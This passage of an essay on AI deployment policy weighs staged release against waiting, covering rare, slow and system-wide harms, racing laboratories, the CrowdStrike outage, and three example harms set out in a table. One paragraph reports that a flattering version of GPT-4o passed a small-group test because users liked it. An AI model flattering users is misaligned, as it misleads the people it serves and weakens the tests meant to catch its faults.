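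A small trial of software can reveal even a rare fault. If a product has a million users and a fault affects one in a thousand, a 5 percent release will produce about 50 cases. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style article, Gans himself favours small-scale experiments over a pause, which makes sense if a trial reveals more than its share of the faults. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) similarly argued that if only developing land can provide the information needed, the decision depends on how much a little development reveals.

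They also asked how often development is necessary for learning. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but a biologist can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Some of AI's harms can likewise be studied before release, while others are hard to study that way. A pharmacist can find a wrong dose by reading a chatbot's answers before anyone acts on them. But according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, the effects of misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. Researchers can test how one pupil uses a chatbot for an essay in a laboratory, but they can't easily learn there what happens to a school once every pupil has one.

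Some harms take both use and time to appear, so *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning over time. It assumes that nobody can reverse an increase in scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on how widely a company may deploy or develop a technology, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. Below the cap, the company can go as slowly as it likes. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what the company wants. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to keep following. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommends a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

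A cap that rises after good news is a staged release controlled by a regulator. The proof assumes that the regulator can work out the best path from its own information. This is a demanding assumption, because the agency may not know what is inside the newest model.

### What waiting costs

While a developer waits, people go without the product's benefits. Altman's refusal to give up AI's gains for a guarantee against harm is reasonable when the harm is small or reversible. In the first row of the table of values, a cautious developer gives up a fifth of the product's value, which is more than the added protection is worth.

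The comparison also has to include the harm that people do without AI. Suppose doctors in a hospital group make 100 dangerous prescribing errors a month. New software would prevent 40 of them and introduce 10 new ones. If the group waits a year for a version without the new errors, its patients will suffer 360 more errors than if it had used the imperfect one. The group would do better to use the software now and install the improved version when it arrives, as long as its doctors remain able to catch the new errors. Some patients will be harmed who would have been safe without the software, and they may deserve compensation, but that isn't a reason to prefer the larger number of errors.

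Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where waiting for better science can avoid wasteful spending but also allows more warming. Similarly, a patient could die while regulators are still examining a diagnostic tool that would have helped.

Rivals reduce the value of waiting too. In the case where the harm can't be stopped and tests can find the fault, releasing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8. If there is a 75 percent chance that a rival will release an identical product anyway, waiting is worth only 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 to society, which is still better than releasing now. The rival changes the answer only if its product is worse. If the rival's product has a 30 percent chance of the fault, its release is worth −4, and waiting is worth 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 8 = −1. Releasing now is then better, but only if it keeps the rival's product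 off the market. A developer that uses this argument needs evidence that its own product is safer and that customers would choose it instead.

Common rules make waiting much more useful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a rule that suits them jointly, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the improvement is only illustrative. The reason for the improvement is easier to accept: each laboratory gets the full advantage of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger it adds. If one slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. In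 September 2026, six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but, as Gan notes, sets no limit on speed.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory can wait only as long as its lead over a rival, who would need about a year to catch up if the laboratory stopped. Under one policy that fits within that year, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models on the usual schedule while still using any spare computing power for safety. In the scenario, customers get no service for two years and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research turns out more productive, another version of the policy reduces that loss to about 4 percent. So customers can lose fairly little over several years even with a long delay, but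 only if safety research works well enough to make use of the time.

### Where staged release fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, all of which had received it within 78 minutes. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals, among others. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required a 21st piece of data from software that supplied only 20, which crashed the computers. About 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

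This is the kind of fault that a staged release handles best, because the failure was immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed and the company could have spared the rest. It has since introduced staged deployment. But the mismatch had already gone unnoticed through several live deployments because none of those updates had used the 21st piece of data, and the first stage of a release can likewise succeed despite a fault if nothing in that stage triggers it.

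Rare harms are harder to catch. In the painkiller example, bad advice puts one user in 100,000 in hospital. A first release to 50,000 people has only a 39 percent chance of producing at least one case, and nobody would blame the chatbot for a single case of liver damage. The chance of three or more cases, which might make a doctor suspicious, is about 1 percent. The developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Reading the chatbot's answers is a much better way to find this fault, since every user gets the same wrong dose but very few fall ill.

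A trial can end before a slow harm appears, however many people take part. A two-week trial can't show whether doctors lose skill over three years of using AI. If a harm takes a year to appear, a month without problems is little reason to expand the release from 5 to 20 percent of hospitals. The developer could leave some hospitals without the software for longer and compare them with the rest, but those hospitals would also go without its benefits.

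Other harms appear only when nearly everyone uses the system. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects a good applicant, and each firm that doesn't use it has a 20 percent chance of interviewing her. She applies to 20 firms. If none of them uses the software, her chance of getting no interview is about 1.2 percent. If one does, it rises to about 1.4 percent, and if all 20 do, she is certain to get none. A trial with 5 percent of firms across the country would therefore miss the problem almost entirely. Testing the software at every firm in one town would reveal the problem much sooner, but would put more of the risk on that town's applicants.

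A trial can also measure the wrong thing. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed its test on a small group because users liked it, and a larger group would probably have liked it too. OpenAI later acknowledged that its tests lacked the right signals, and said it might let volunteers try models early and give direct feedback. Volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but people who enjoy trying new chatbots could also be less troubled by their faults.

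A developer that publishes a model's weights can't release them in stages, because the first people to download them can share them with everyone else.

### Three harms compared

The first harm in the table is a chatbot's scattered factual errors, such as a wrong opening time for a museum. The second is a bias shared by several companies' hiring tools, which all undervalue people who took time off work to care for a relative. The third is a gradual loss of skill among doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel.

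The three harms call for different decisions mainly because the missing information comes from different sources. The developer can correct most scattered errors after release, so there is little to gain by waiting to learn more. Auditors can find the hiring bias by running old applications through the tools, and a lost job is hard to give back, so it is worth waiting for an audit. Only prolonged use can show how much skill doctors lose, so hospitals have to begin using AI in some places, but they should keep a comparison group. Each cell lists the test result, then the response it supports.

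| Test | Scattered factual errors | Shared bias in hiring tools | Loss of professional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does spreading reduce the total? | Only if the errors are trivial. Count serious ones separately. | No. Count the people rejected, not the average loss. | No. Count the growths that doctors miss. |
| Do the errors cancel? | In totals, but not for the person misled. Help users check answers. | No, the tools reject the same people. Audit them together. | No, skills fall in the same direction. Test doctors without AI. |
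| Does the harm fade, persist or grow? | It mostly fades. Correct errors that people or models copy. | It can grow as a career gap gets longer. Stop penalising the gap. | Nobody knows yet. Schedule work without AI and track trainees separately. |
| Who has a reason to fix it? | The developer, if users notice. Rely on competition there and audit the rest. | Hardly anyone. Use liability or compulsory audits. | Hospitals, but missed growths surface late. Require reports of unaided results. |
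| Can a fix reach it? | Yes, if the developer runs the model. Update it quickly. | It can help future applicants. Offer reviews before employers fill the job. | Only slowly. Keep enough practised staff to cover a failure. |
| Will society adapt in time? | Probably. Teach people which answers to check. | Not while applicants can't see the pattern. Publish rejection rates. | Perhaps, while experienced doctors can still teach. Protect training time now. |
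| Does it last into the distant future? | Very unlikely. Give it no extra weight. | Unlikely. Decide on the harm to people now. | Unlikely in one profession. Protect the skills of people who check AI. |
| Release now, in stages or wait? | Release now and monitor. | Wait for a joint audit, then start with one local job market. | Release in stages, with a long-term comparison group. |
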